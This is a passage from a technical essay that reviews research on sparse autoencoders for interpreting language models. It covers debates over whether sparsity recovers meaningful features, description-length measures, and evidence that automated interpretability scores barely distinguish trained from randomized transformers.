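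One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does anything similar, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This concept is certainly rare, and the researchers could measure its rarity from the characters alone, without the autoencoder. But they chose it partly because it was easy to check, and a dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty will have rarely active latents whether or not most concepts are rare.

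To find out whether typical latents were as clear, one author scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14 and covered how well an interpretation fitted the activating text and the effect on the model's output, how specific it was, and how confident the rater felt. Many neurons seem clear if one looks only at the text that activates them most, so the rater scored 412 intervals from across the whole range of activation strengths, taken from 162 latents and neurons. The median interval scored 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

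Automated tests supported the same conclusion. The language model Claude wrote explanations of latents and neurons, then used each explanation to judge which tokens that latent or neuron made the network more likely to produce. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

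I find the results about output the most convincing, because the autoencoder never receives information about how the model uses its activations. If a latent responds to Arabic and also makes Arabic output more likely, that second effect did not come from the autoencoder's training. An autoencoder trained on a copy of the network with shuffled weights produced many latents for single tokens, and others that Bricken and colleagues could not interpret. High scores look less conclusive after later work by Shi and colleagues, who report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do nearly as well on several common tests.

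The comparison with neurons also doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to sparsity. The dictionary had eight times as many directions as there were neurons, and human judgements of meaning helped to choose it, because the researchers tuned the method partly by checking whether the latents seemed interpretable. They had looked for a purely statistical guide and tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but this didn't generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed.

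### The rarest latents

Before the ratings, Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 latents that were never active in a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 (about 7% of the dictionary) that were active on fewer than one in a million. They reported that almost none of the latents in such ultra-rare groups were interpretable, while almost all of the more active ones were, though they called both observations anecdotal. They suspected that the ultra-rare group was a by-product of training the autoencoder and did not reflect anything in the language model.

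Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that more than half of his latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents detected the same direction, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. Nanda could not interpret the direction, but it also appeared when he trained with different random seeds, which suggested that it was a real property of the model.

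Activation frequency alone therefore does not separate the meaningful latents from the rest. If a larger model had a latent for one of the 2022 paper's lesser-known authors, that latent could easily be active on fewer than one in a million tokens, and a frequency filter would discard it. Bricken and colleagues could separate the groups more reliably by also using each latent's bias and how closely its encoder and decoder directions matched.

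The dictionaries also contain rarely active latents for common things. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. A latent for "the" in physics is active less often than one for "the" or one for physics, and using it alone incurs a smaller L1 penalty than using both of the others. Bricken and colleagues thought the penalty might favor such combined latents too strongly. But they also thought the network might really represent the combination, because adding the effects of "the" and of physics would give less precise predictions than a feature for the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

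## The objection that useful concepts combine freely, 2023 to 2024

Dictionaries of interpretable latents seemed to show that language models store many more concepts than they have dimensions. Neel Nanda made this point in December 2023, in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue. He asked what else could explain half the latents being interpretable in a dictionary with 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. Lucius Bushnaq, who doubted that superposition was real, answered with a thought experiment.

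### The network that draws animals

Bushnaq considered a hypothetical network that draws animals on request. When a user types "draw me a giraffe", the first thirty layers encode the request as fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into shapes by pure geometry, and none of their steps depend on whether the animal is a giraffe. A researcher who doesn't know how the network works then trains a sparse autoencoder on the later layers, using requests for many different animals. Bushnaq guessed that the latents would be "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and that a larger dictionary would add "fat giraffe".

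The fifty numbers are a much better explanation of how the network draws than superposition, although the researcher might conclude that the network stores all these animals that way. Someone could set the numbers by hand to make the network draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns and the early layers could not produce those settings.

"Giraffe" is nameable here, and giraffes are real, but the drawing layers don't use "giraffe" as a variable. The usual intervention test would miss this, because adding the "giraffe" direction to a neutral activation moves all fifty numbers to a giraffe's values, and the network draws a giraffe whether or not it uses the concept. The same doubt applies to the latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues found. The latent affects the output, but the network might still represent Arabic as a typical combination of values for several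 other variables.

Bushnaq's general claim was that "good summary variables are highly compositional, not sparse". A gas can have any temperature at any volume, so two numbers cover a huge range of states. A network that processes images might likewise have one variable for how tree-like something is and another for its size. A sparse autoencoder could return "bush", "house" and "fir", which are only particular settings of those two variables. Bushnaq expected human concepts to be summary variables too, and therefore not to appear as sparse latents. That last step is hard to accept, because "giraffe" and "bush" are ordinary human concepts, and people seem to use both specific categories like these and summary variables.

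The argument also conflates two properties. Variables combine freely if any value of one can occur with any value of the other, and they are dense if they are nearly always active. Temperature and volume have both properties. "Cat" and "car" were independent but rare, and the L1 penalty favoured the right axes for them. Temperature is difficult for a sparse method because it always has a value. Its independence from volume, if anything, helps.

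Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes this more exact for an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and non-negative latents by asking which sets of latents are stable, meaning no small change to them lowers the loss. A set is stable if, whenever one latent is off, the others still cover their full range. Variables that combine freely meet this condition as long as each is sometimes off. Two latents that are never off together can be unstable if their directions are closely aligned, because merging them then has little downside. However, a stable solution isn't necessarily the best one, and a larger dictionary may have better ones.

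### Many tasks, one at a time

The next day a commenter called nostalgebraist replied that a language model is unlike the drawing network because it does a huge number of different things. A representation in which everything could combine freely would have to allow for an animal of a certain height, a Latin sentence in the subjunctive and a half-finished piece of Rust code, all at once. Such states practically never occur, so the model can reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. Variables may be dense within a task, but they are rare overall because each task is rare.

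For example, 1,000 equally common tasks with fifty variables each would involve 50,000 variables, but only fifty would be active at a time, as superposition theory requires.

This rescues the premise that concepts are rare. It doesn't rescue the inference that sparsity finds the right axes, as the cost comparison for two concepts shows. Suppose that a task makes up a share *t* of all inputs, and that two of its variables are each active, independently, on a share *w* of the task's inputs. Each variable is then active with probability *p*, and both with probability *q*:

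$$p = tw, \qquad q = tw^2, \qquad \frac{q}{p} = w$$

The rarity of the task cancels out. The L1 penalty is lower on the turned axes when *q*/*p* exceeds about 0.586, so minimising it mixes two variables that are each active on 60% of their task's inputs, whether the task is everything the model does or a millionth of it.

Variables with graded values can be harder still. Suppose two such variables are zero except during a task that takes up 1% of inputs, when both follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. Each variable then has a kurtosis of 300 and looks extremely sparse, but every other direction in their plane has exactly the same kurtosis, because the cloud of points is round. Sparsity can pick out the plane that belongs to the task, but no statistic of the activations can pick out the axes within it.

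Nostalgebraist conceded that the sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from representing a task by its separate variables, and that with a single task and a big dictionary the result would be as bad as Bushnaq described. But Nostalgebraist hoped that limited space would change this when a dictionary has to cover every task. Such a dictionary may not have room for a separate latent for each of a thousand animals, so fifty attributes that are all active together might be a better use of latents.

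But the best use of a limited dictionary is not necessarily to treat all tasks alike. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating latents. The autoencoder minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where *p_i* is how often feature *i* occurs and *L_i*(*n_i*) is the loss on that feature when it has *n_i* latents. An on-off feature needs only one latent, so if all features are of this kind, the autoencoder learns them in order of frequency. Other features are manifolds, continuous shapes such as a circle, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering a circle with more and more latents, each active on a smaller arc. Leaving the sparsity cost aside, a latent that removes 1% of the loss on a feature active on 10% of inputs is worth as much as one that captures a whole new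 feature active on 0.1%. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

A limited dictionary could therefore list every animal for the most common tasks and leave out the rarest tasks. Michaud and colleagues couldn't tell whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows how often the true features occur or what shapes they have. They also found some evidence for nostalgebraist's view. When the points on a toy manifold also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. Real features may well be like that, since most presumably vary in strength.

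How much of a task's inner structure an autoencoder preserves also depends on how many latents the researcher allows to be active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested this on artificial mixtures of known manifolds with a true sparsity of 4. A small group of latents could reconstruct each manifold best when the autoencoder had about four active latents. When it had fewer, unrelated latents covered separate pieces of each manifold. Nobody knows the right number in advance for a language model.

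Nostalgebraist's argument also doesn't cover variables that many tasks share. A network might use one direction for the size of animals, houses and economies, and that direction would be active much more often than any one task comes up.

### Coloured shapes and loop counters

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, gave a smaller example of the same problem. A model represents three shapes, each in three colours. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe all nine combinations with two latents active each time. A dictionary of nine can give each combination, such as "red circle", its own latent, so that only one is active each time. The second dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't represent colour and shape as separate properties.

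If the dictionary can grow without limit, it can have one latent for every data point. Reconstruction is then perfect and L0 is 1, the lowest possible, but the dictionary is just a copy of the data. Smith compares such a dictionary to a number system in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Its inventor, Funes, gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

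Dorrell finds a similar limit for the L1 penalty. As the dictionary widens, its latents divide the data more finely, until each group of activations that point in the same direction and differ only in strength has its own latent. So the attributes in Bushnaq's network might be stable in a small dictionary but be replaced by "giraffe" and "fat giraffe" in a large one.

Smith also worried about variables that a network uses but that have no meaning in terms of its input. For example, a program that repeats a step needs a counter to determine when to stop. If a network had a direction for such a counter, the texts that activated it might have nothing visible in common, and understanding the direction would require understanding the procedure that used it. Smith had seen a milder case in small language models called Pythia. Some latents appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural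 in sentences with relative clauses, but the texts that produced their strongest activations suggested something more specific.

The counter is a problem more for how researchers judge latents than for sparsity. A sparse method might find the counter's direction, but auto-interpretability scoring would then rate the latent as meaningless. The coloured shapes are more serious for anyone who relies on scores to show that a dictionary has found the right units, because a "red circle" latent would get an excellent score despite combining two concepts.

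### Composed features in a toy experiment

Demian Till, in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), had already explained how an autoencoder could represent combinations of common concepts instead of rarer concepts. Suppose that concepts 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and that concept 3 is rare. An autoencoder with three latents may use them for "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 with 2", leaving none for concept 3. A fourth latent may not help, because if 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, it might represent another mixture of the two. Till thought this was why Bricken and colleagues had found so many latents for "the" in different kinds of text.

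Three weeks later, a group of researchers tested Till's argument on a small network of the kind Elhage and colleagues had used. Each input combined one of two features from one set (say, colours) with one of two from another (say, shapes), each with a strength between 0 and 1. All four pairings were equally common. The network stored the two colours as opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes as opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the network's activations, giving each about four directions to learn, and most of the learned directions represented pairings of a colour and a shape. When the colour and the shape always had the same strength, only one of five autoencoders found any of the network's original directions. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders still learned pairings almost every time.

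A commenter objected that if the strengths are always equal, the data lie exactly on the diagonals between the axes, so the pairings are arguably the true features. One of the experimenters agreed. The L1 penalty is also lower for the pairings when the strengths are independent, which seems a fairer test because colour and shape then combine freely. In this case the activations fill a square, and their L1 norm averages 1 on the original axes and √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, on the diagonals.

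This was a test of dense variables, since every input had both a colour and a shape, and each of the four features was active on half of the inputs. In another version, three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. There the penalty was lower on the original axes (about 0.63) than on the diagonals (about 0.77), the reverse of the first version, and the autoencoders found the original features more often, though not reliably. The penalty can't explain the remaining failures, so training probably stopped short of the best solution. An extra penalty on overlapping directions, which Till had proposed, didn't help in this network.

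### Counting the bits

If sparsity rewards memorised combinations, perhaps researchers should measure something else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else with an agreed accuracy. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then the active latents for each input. With *D* latents in the dictionary and *B* bits for the strength of each active one, an input takes at most roughly

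$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent is active. Sparser codes have a smaller L0 but usually need a larger dictionary, so the shortest description lies somewhere between the extremes.

For one layer of GPT-2, an autoencoder with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the layer's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues also considered a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculated that it would take 13,993 bits. The formula gives about 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms in its brackets instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the autoencoder because it reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are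 exact.

They then trained autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The narrow, dense dictionaries contained small fragments or points, and the wide, sparse ones contained something close to whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description contained strokes that could appear in several different digits. This is encouraging because people write digits with strokes, and choosing the shortest description recovered them without using any information about strokes. However, the experiment used a single small dataset, and the researchers judged the strokes by eye.

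Does description length remove the preference for combinations? Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two latents, for concepts A and B, with three latents that are never active together: "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. To get the description length, they add up the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to report whether it is on:

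$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

They found that separate latents give the shorter description when A and B are weakly correlated, but that a latent for the combination is worth having when they are strongly correlated.

For rare concepts, however, even a weak correlation is "strong" enough for description length to favor a latent for the combination. If A and B are each active on 1% of inputs and are independent, two latents take 0.1616 bits per input and three (A alone, B alone, and both together) take 0.1617, so two are only slightly better. If A and B instead occur together on 0.9% of inputs, as thunder and lightning might, three latents take only 0.097 bits. When both concepts are rare, three latents take fewer bits once the concepts occur together more than about *e* (2.7) times as often as chance would predict, which here means on more than 0.027% of inputs. Many pairs of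 concepts in ordinary text, such as "dog" and "barking", must be well past this point. Description length therefore still favors combinations in most of the cases that matter, though no longer in every case.

Even when concepts are independent, adding up entropies can favour memorised combinations over separate latents. In Smith's example, suppose that all nine coloured shapes are equally common. Each of the six separate latents is active on a third of inputs, and their entropies add up to 5.51 bits. Each of the nine memorised combinations is active on a ninth, and their entropies add up to 4.53 bits. The combinations have the lower total because adding entropies ignores the fact that a shape has exactly one colour, so the six-latent code repeatedly uses bits to send information the receiver could have worked out. A code that used this fact would need log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, with either dictionary,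 and the six latents would then be better because their dictionary is shorter.

The answer therefore depends on which regularities the code can use. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with "animal" and "bird". An ordinary autoencoder keeps fewer latents active by learning "bird" and "animal other than a bird". This is related to feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. A code that sends "animal" first, and mentions birds only if there is an animal, is always shorter, even though it has more active latents. If 10% of inputs mention animals and 2% mention birds, the average length falls from 0.544 to 0.541 bits per input.

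Bushnaq's drawing network is a harder case for the proposal. At 7 bits each, the fifty attributes take 350 bits, while naming one of a thousand animals and giving its strength takes about 17. If users ask only for animals on the list, and each animal always has the same attributes, the list gives a much shorter description of the activations once there is enough data to offset the bits needed for the larger dictionary. The fifty attributes are still the better account of how the network draws, since they also predict what happens with a unicorn. Measuring that advantage would require counting the bits needed to describe the network's computation as well as its activations.

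A later comparison by the same criterion supports part of nostalgebraist's picture. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studied dictionaries for visual concepts in which latents switch on in blocks, so a block can be rare while the variables inside it are dense. These dictionaries described the activations more compactly than ordinary sparse autoencoders did. The description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block, far fewer than the fifty attributes of the drawing network.

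## Rare but meaningless features, 2023 to 2026

Rarity can't be enough to make a pattern meaningful, as a little probability shows. Two concepts can't occur together more often than either one occurs:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min\big(P(A),\, P(B)\big)$$

Anyone who looks for rare patterns will find far more combinations of concepts than single concepts. For example, 1,000 independent concepts, each active on 1% of inputs, form 499,500 pairs, each active on 0.01% of inputs, and about 166 million triples, each active on one input in a million. A few of these pairs might interest someone, but most will be arbitrary, such as "mentions a dog and a tax return".

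Most rare patterns are arbitrary sets of tokens, not combinations of concepts. There are about 10^442 ways to pick 100 tokens from a text of a million. Each selection is a pattern active on 0.01% of the text, and in nearly all of them the tokens have nothing in common beyond being in the same selection.

However, a sparse autoencoder doesn't simply choose the rarest patterns. It also has to rebuild the activations, and a latent that is hardly ever active hardly ever helps. Suppose the 1,000 concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, each has the value 1 when active, and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. If the dictionary lacks one of the concepts, a latent for it lowers the loss by (1 − λ/2)², or about 0.90, whenever the concept is active. A latent for a pair of concepts that already have their own latents mainly saves on the L1 penalty. It lowers the loss by

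$$(2 - \sqrt{2})\,\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} \approx 0.056$$

whenever both are active. After allowing for how often each case arises, the missing concept is worth about 1,600 times as much as the pair. Pairs become attractive only when the dictionary has latents to spare.

A latent for a pair of concepts comes closer in value to a latent for a new concept when some concepts are much more common than others. Two independent concepts that are each active on 10% of inputs occur together on 1%, and a latent for that pair is worth as much as one for a new concept active on about 0.06%. This quantifies Demian Till's worry that combinations of common concepts would crowd out rare concepts. So if an autoencoder has meaningless latents, they are more likely to represent combinations of common concepts than arbitrary rare patterns.

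Because the latents are trained to reconstruct the activations, they reflect structure in the activations. That structure may come from the input text rather than from anything the network has learned. Researchers can separate the two sources by training autoencoders on the activations of untrained networks.

### Random weights

In the same 2023 discussion as Lucius Bushnaq's animal-drawing network, a commenter who had worked with Aaron Mueller and David Bau described an early test. They trained autoencoders on the feed-forward layers of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, then replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized model.

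In the second set of autoencoders, the most interesting latents responded to single tokens, such as "man", and most of the others were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. When the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input) and randomised everything else, the best latents responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". In this small test the frequent latents were the meaningless ones, while the rare ones at least corresponded to words.

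The commenter also gave two reasons to expect better latents from a trained network. First, next-token prediction rewards a network for detecting correlations in text, so most clusters in its activations should correspond to something it has learned. Second, an autoencoder can reconstruct more clusters by learning directions that combine. If the activations form clusters centred on *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and *y* + *z*, and the dictionary has room for only two directions, it should learn *y* and *z*, because adding them also gives *y* + *z*.

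The researchers had judged the latents by eye. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual automatic scores would reveal the same difference. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the stream had dimensions, kept the 32 largest active, and trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

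| Version | Weights | Token vectors | Fuzzing scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High | Rises through the layers |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training | Similar to trained, especially in larger models | Low |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Random | Similar to trained, especially in larger models | Low |
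| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Learned | Similar to trained, especially in larger models | Low |
| Control | Learned | New random noise each time a token appears | Near chance | High throughout |

For the fuzzing test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote the explanations and made the predictions for 100 random latents from each autoencoder. The randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. They scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference using a one-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and measures of reconstruction followed broadly the same pattern.

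The control is useful because it keeps the trained weights but destroys the text, the reverse of the randomised versions. Scores stayed high when the weights were randomised but not when the text was destroyed.

The size of the dictionaries may explain some of the narrowing. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model's dictionary had 32,768 latents, fewer than one per token. The largest model's had 262,144, or about five per token, which is enough for each token to have its own latent. Heap and colleagues similarly speculate that latents become more specific, and so easier to explain, as autoencoders grow.

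### Telling "Stark" from a concept

Heap and colleagues expected the latents to differ in kind even where the scores were similar, so they measured how many different tokens activated each one. They took the passages that activated a latent most strongly, added up its activation on each token in the vocabulary, and divided by the total to get a share *p_t* for each token *t*. The token entropy is then

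$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, it tended to stay low. For example, one latent in layer 20 of a randomised model responded to "Stark" in the names of a symphony orchestra from Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The automatic explanation wrongly described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another latent responded to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders".

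These latents are rare, and a person can easily name what they respond to, so they count as concepts under the broadest definition. But a latent for the token "Christian" also responds to the name Hans Christian Andersen, so it wouldn't satisfy someone looking for a latent for Christianity. A random network can keep that token distinct from other tokens, but it hasn't learned to distinguish the religion from the middle name.

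The control had high entropy everywhere, yet its latents were close to impossible to explain, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. These latents responded to many different tokens, and an explanation still predicted which ones. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more kinds of token were generally harder to explain.

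The distinction isn't perfect, because trained models also have latents for single tokens. Heap and colleagues print one that responds to "Security". Token entropy also doesn't distinguish single-token latents that the network uses from those it doesn't. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

### Where does the sparsity come from?

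Why would random networks have activations that sparse autoencoders can rebuild and explain at all? Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the input is already sparse and random layers mostly preserve this. If an input *x* is a sum of a few directions, with coefficients *z* that are mostly zero, plus a little noise ε, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives another sum of the same kind:

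$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from the columns of *D* to those of *WD*, but the sparse coefficients are the same. Text is an extreme case because each position contains exactly one token. If every token has its own vector, a dictionary with one latent per token can reconstruct the input to the first layer perfectly with an L0 of 1, whether the vectors are learned or random.

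The other hypothesis is that random layers create sparse structure or strengthen existing sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Autoencoders recovered these features almost perfectly when given a suitable penalty and enough latents. They then passed the data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, through a small random network with one hidden layer.

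Before the inputs passed through the random network, autoencoders needed far less activity to describe the sparse data than to describe the noise, for the same explained variance (the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures). Afterwards the difference was much smaller, so the random network's outputs were fairly easy to describe sparsely even when the input had no sparse structure. GloVe word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

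If random layers preserve the sparsity of text, the latents correspond to real factors in the data, and people can name at least the simple ones. This would support the premise that things in text are rare, but a researcher could find these latents without learning anything about what training did to the network. If random layers instead create the sparsity, a latent may correspond to nothing in the world, and its rarity comes from the network's arithmetic.

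Heap and colleagues leave open which process predominates. Creating sparsity from nothing can't explain the high fuzzing scores, because an explanation has to predict where a latent is active in actual text. Random layers could strengthen sparse structure already in the text, but they could not create a correspondence with it. In the control, reconstruction errors tended to increase in later layers, which is some evidence that layers don't generally create sparsity. However, those layers had trained weights, so random ones might behave differently.

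Heap and colleagues also say there is reason to expect sparse structure to line up with conceptual meaning in language, unlike in chess. Their results from randomised models are mostly evidence that it lines up with tokens. This is a weaker result, because the token "Stark" is about as rare as many concepts.

### Planting 3,200 features

Random networks test whether autoencoders find meaning where there should be little. Synthetic data can test whether they find features that are known to be there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active independently of the others, and about 20 were active on an average input. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. These settings matched the true number of features and the average number active per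 input, neither of which anyone knows for a real language model.

They tried four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, while BatchTopK applies its limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns nested dictionaries. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

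When each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, yet all three methods explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

They then gave the features frequencies ranging from about 0.0003% to 6.3% of inputs, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in real dictionaries. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

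The autoencoders missed most of the rare features that existed, rather than favoring the rarest patterns as one would fear from the conjunction argument. If real concepts are rare, those most at risk of being missed are the ones used as examples for the claim, such as a person whom few texts mention.

The 7 to 9% also sounds worse than it is. In the range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. If the features recovered were exactly the most frequent ones, TopK missed more than half of the features but only about 1% of the activity. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the goal is to explain most of what happens in a network or to list everything it represents. People looking for rare dangerous behaviour, for instance, presumably need the complete list.

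The space was also unusually crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. With 20 features of strength 1 active, these overlaps add up to noise of about 0.45 on each inactive feature. Projecting the input onto each feature's direction will then make around 40 inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one. The same estimate for Google's Gemma 2 2B gives only about five such features, assuming 160 active features out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK did so well when all features were equally common.

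Independent features make the test easier in one respect, because no two tend to occur together the way thunder and lightning do. Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, its directions had an average best match of 0.64 with the true features, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

### Dictionaries that barely learn

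Korznikov and colleagues also reversed Heap and colleagues' experiment by keeping a trained network and randomising parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. In one version, the researchers froze the decoder with random directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, they froze a random encoder, so training could change only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

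The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary autoencoder train. After 5% of its training, it already explained 80% of the variance (86% at the end), even though most of its directions had hardly moved.

For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 gave these results:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
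| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

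The frozen versions' main interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. This is a detection score, on which guessing would get 0.5. Some of the best explanations were for fairly abstract things, such as future events and deadlines, or words for kindness and other positive traits.

The near-match in interpretability, however, came from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. Its encoder trained freely, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is all this score measures. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

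A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves training plenty of room to change the directions. A direction can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any useful perpendicular direction learned in training, so it can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature. Without training, the closest of 73,728 random directions in that space would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of being able to match a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for these tests.

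Tightening the limit weakens the objection without removing it. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing fell only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. The learned part of each direction could still have a similarity of about 0.31 with a chosen feature.

Some of the positive results probably come from the tests themselves. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with a property by chance. The editing test trains a mask to select which latents to replace, so it can find a useful set even if no single latent stands for "country".

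The fully trained autoencoders outperformed the frozen versions in most comparisons, although many of the differences were small. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Even so, a researcher who saw only the frozen versions' scores might well have reported a success.

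In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues made a small comparison that concerns rarity directly. They took autoencoders for four layers of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and copies of them with random weights. From each they chose latents active on fewer than 0.1% of images, then looked at images that activated them to different degrees. In two of the layers, some trained latents were clearer than the random ones, but in the other two, many trained latents were also ambiguous. Choosing rare latents evidently didn't guarantee that they would be meaningful.

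### Faulty metrics or empty dictionaries?

Soon after Heap and colleagues released the first version of their paper, then titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", someone asked in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, whether the result was like the dead salmon study that had cast doubt on much of brain imaging. Several defenders of sparse autoencoders thought it was not. One wrote that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, because "activates on this token" is a complete hypothesis that a language model can easily check. High average scores could therefore hide a large difference in quality. The same person had found a latent in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and did not expect to find one in a random model.

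Another participant blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that latents from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models. The entropy results largely support this. The later title also criticizes the metrics rather than the autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained transformers. Korznikov and colleagues also say their work is a criticism of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs".

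This answer is fair, but if average auto-interpretability scores can't distinguish a trained network from a random one, they also can't count as strong evidence that a trained network's latents are meaningful. Defenders have to rely on other evidence, such as the blind ratings that Bricken and colleagues collected. Not everyone in the discussion wanted to defend the autoencoders, and one person was unsurprised that they learn features of the data rather than the model.

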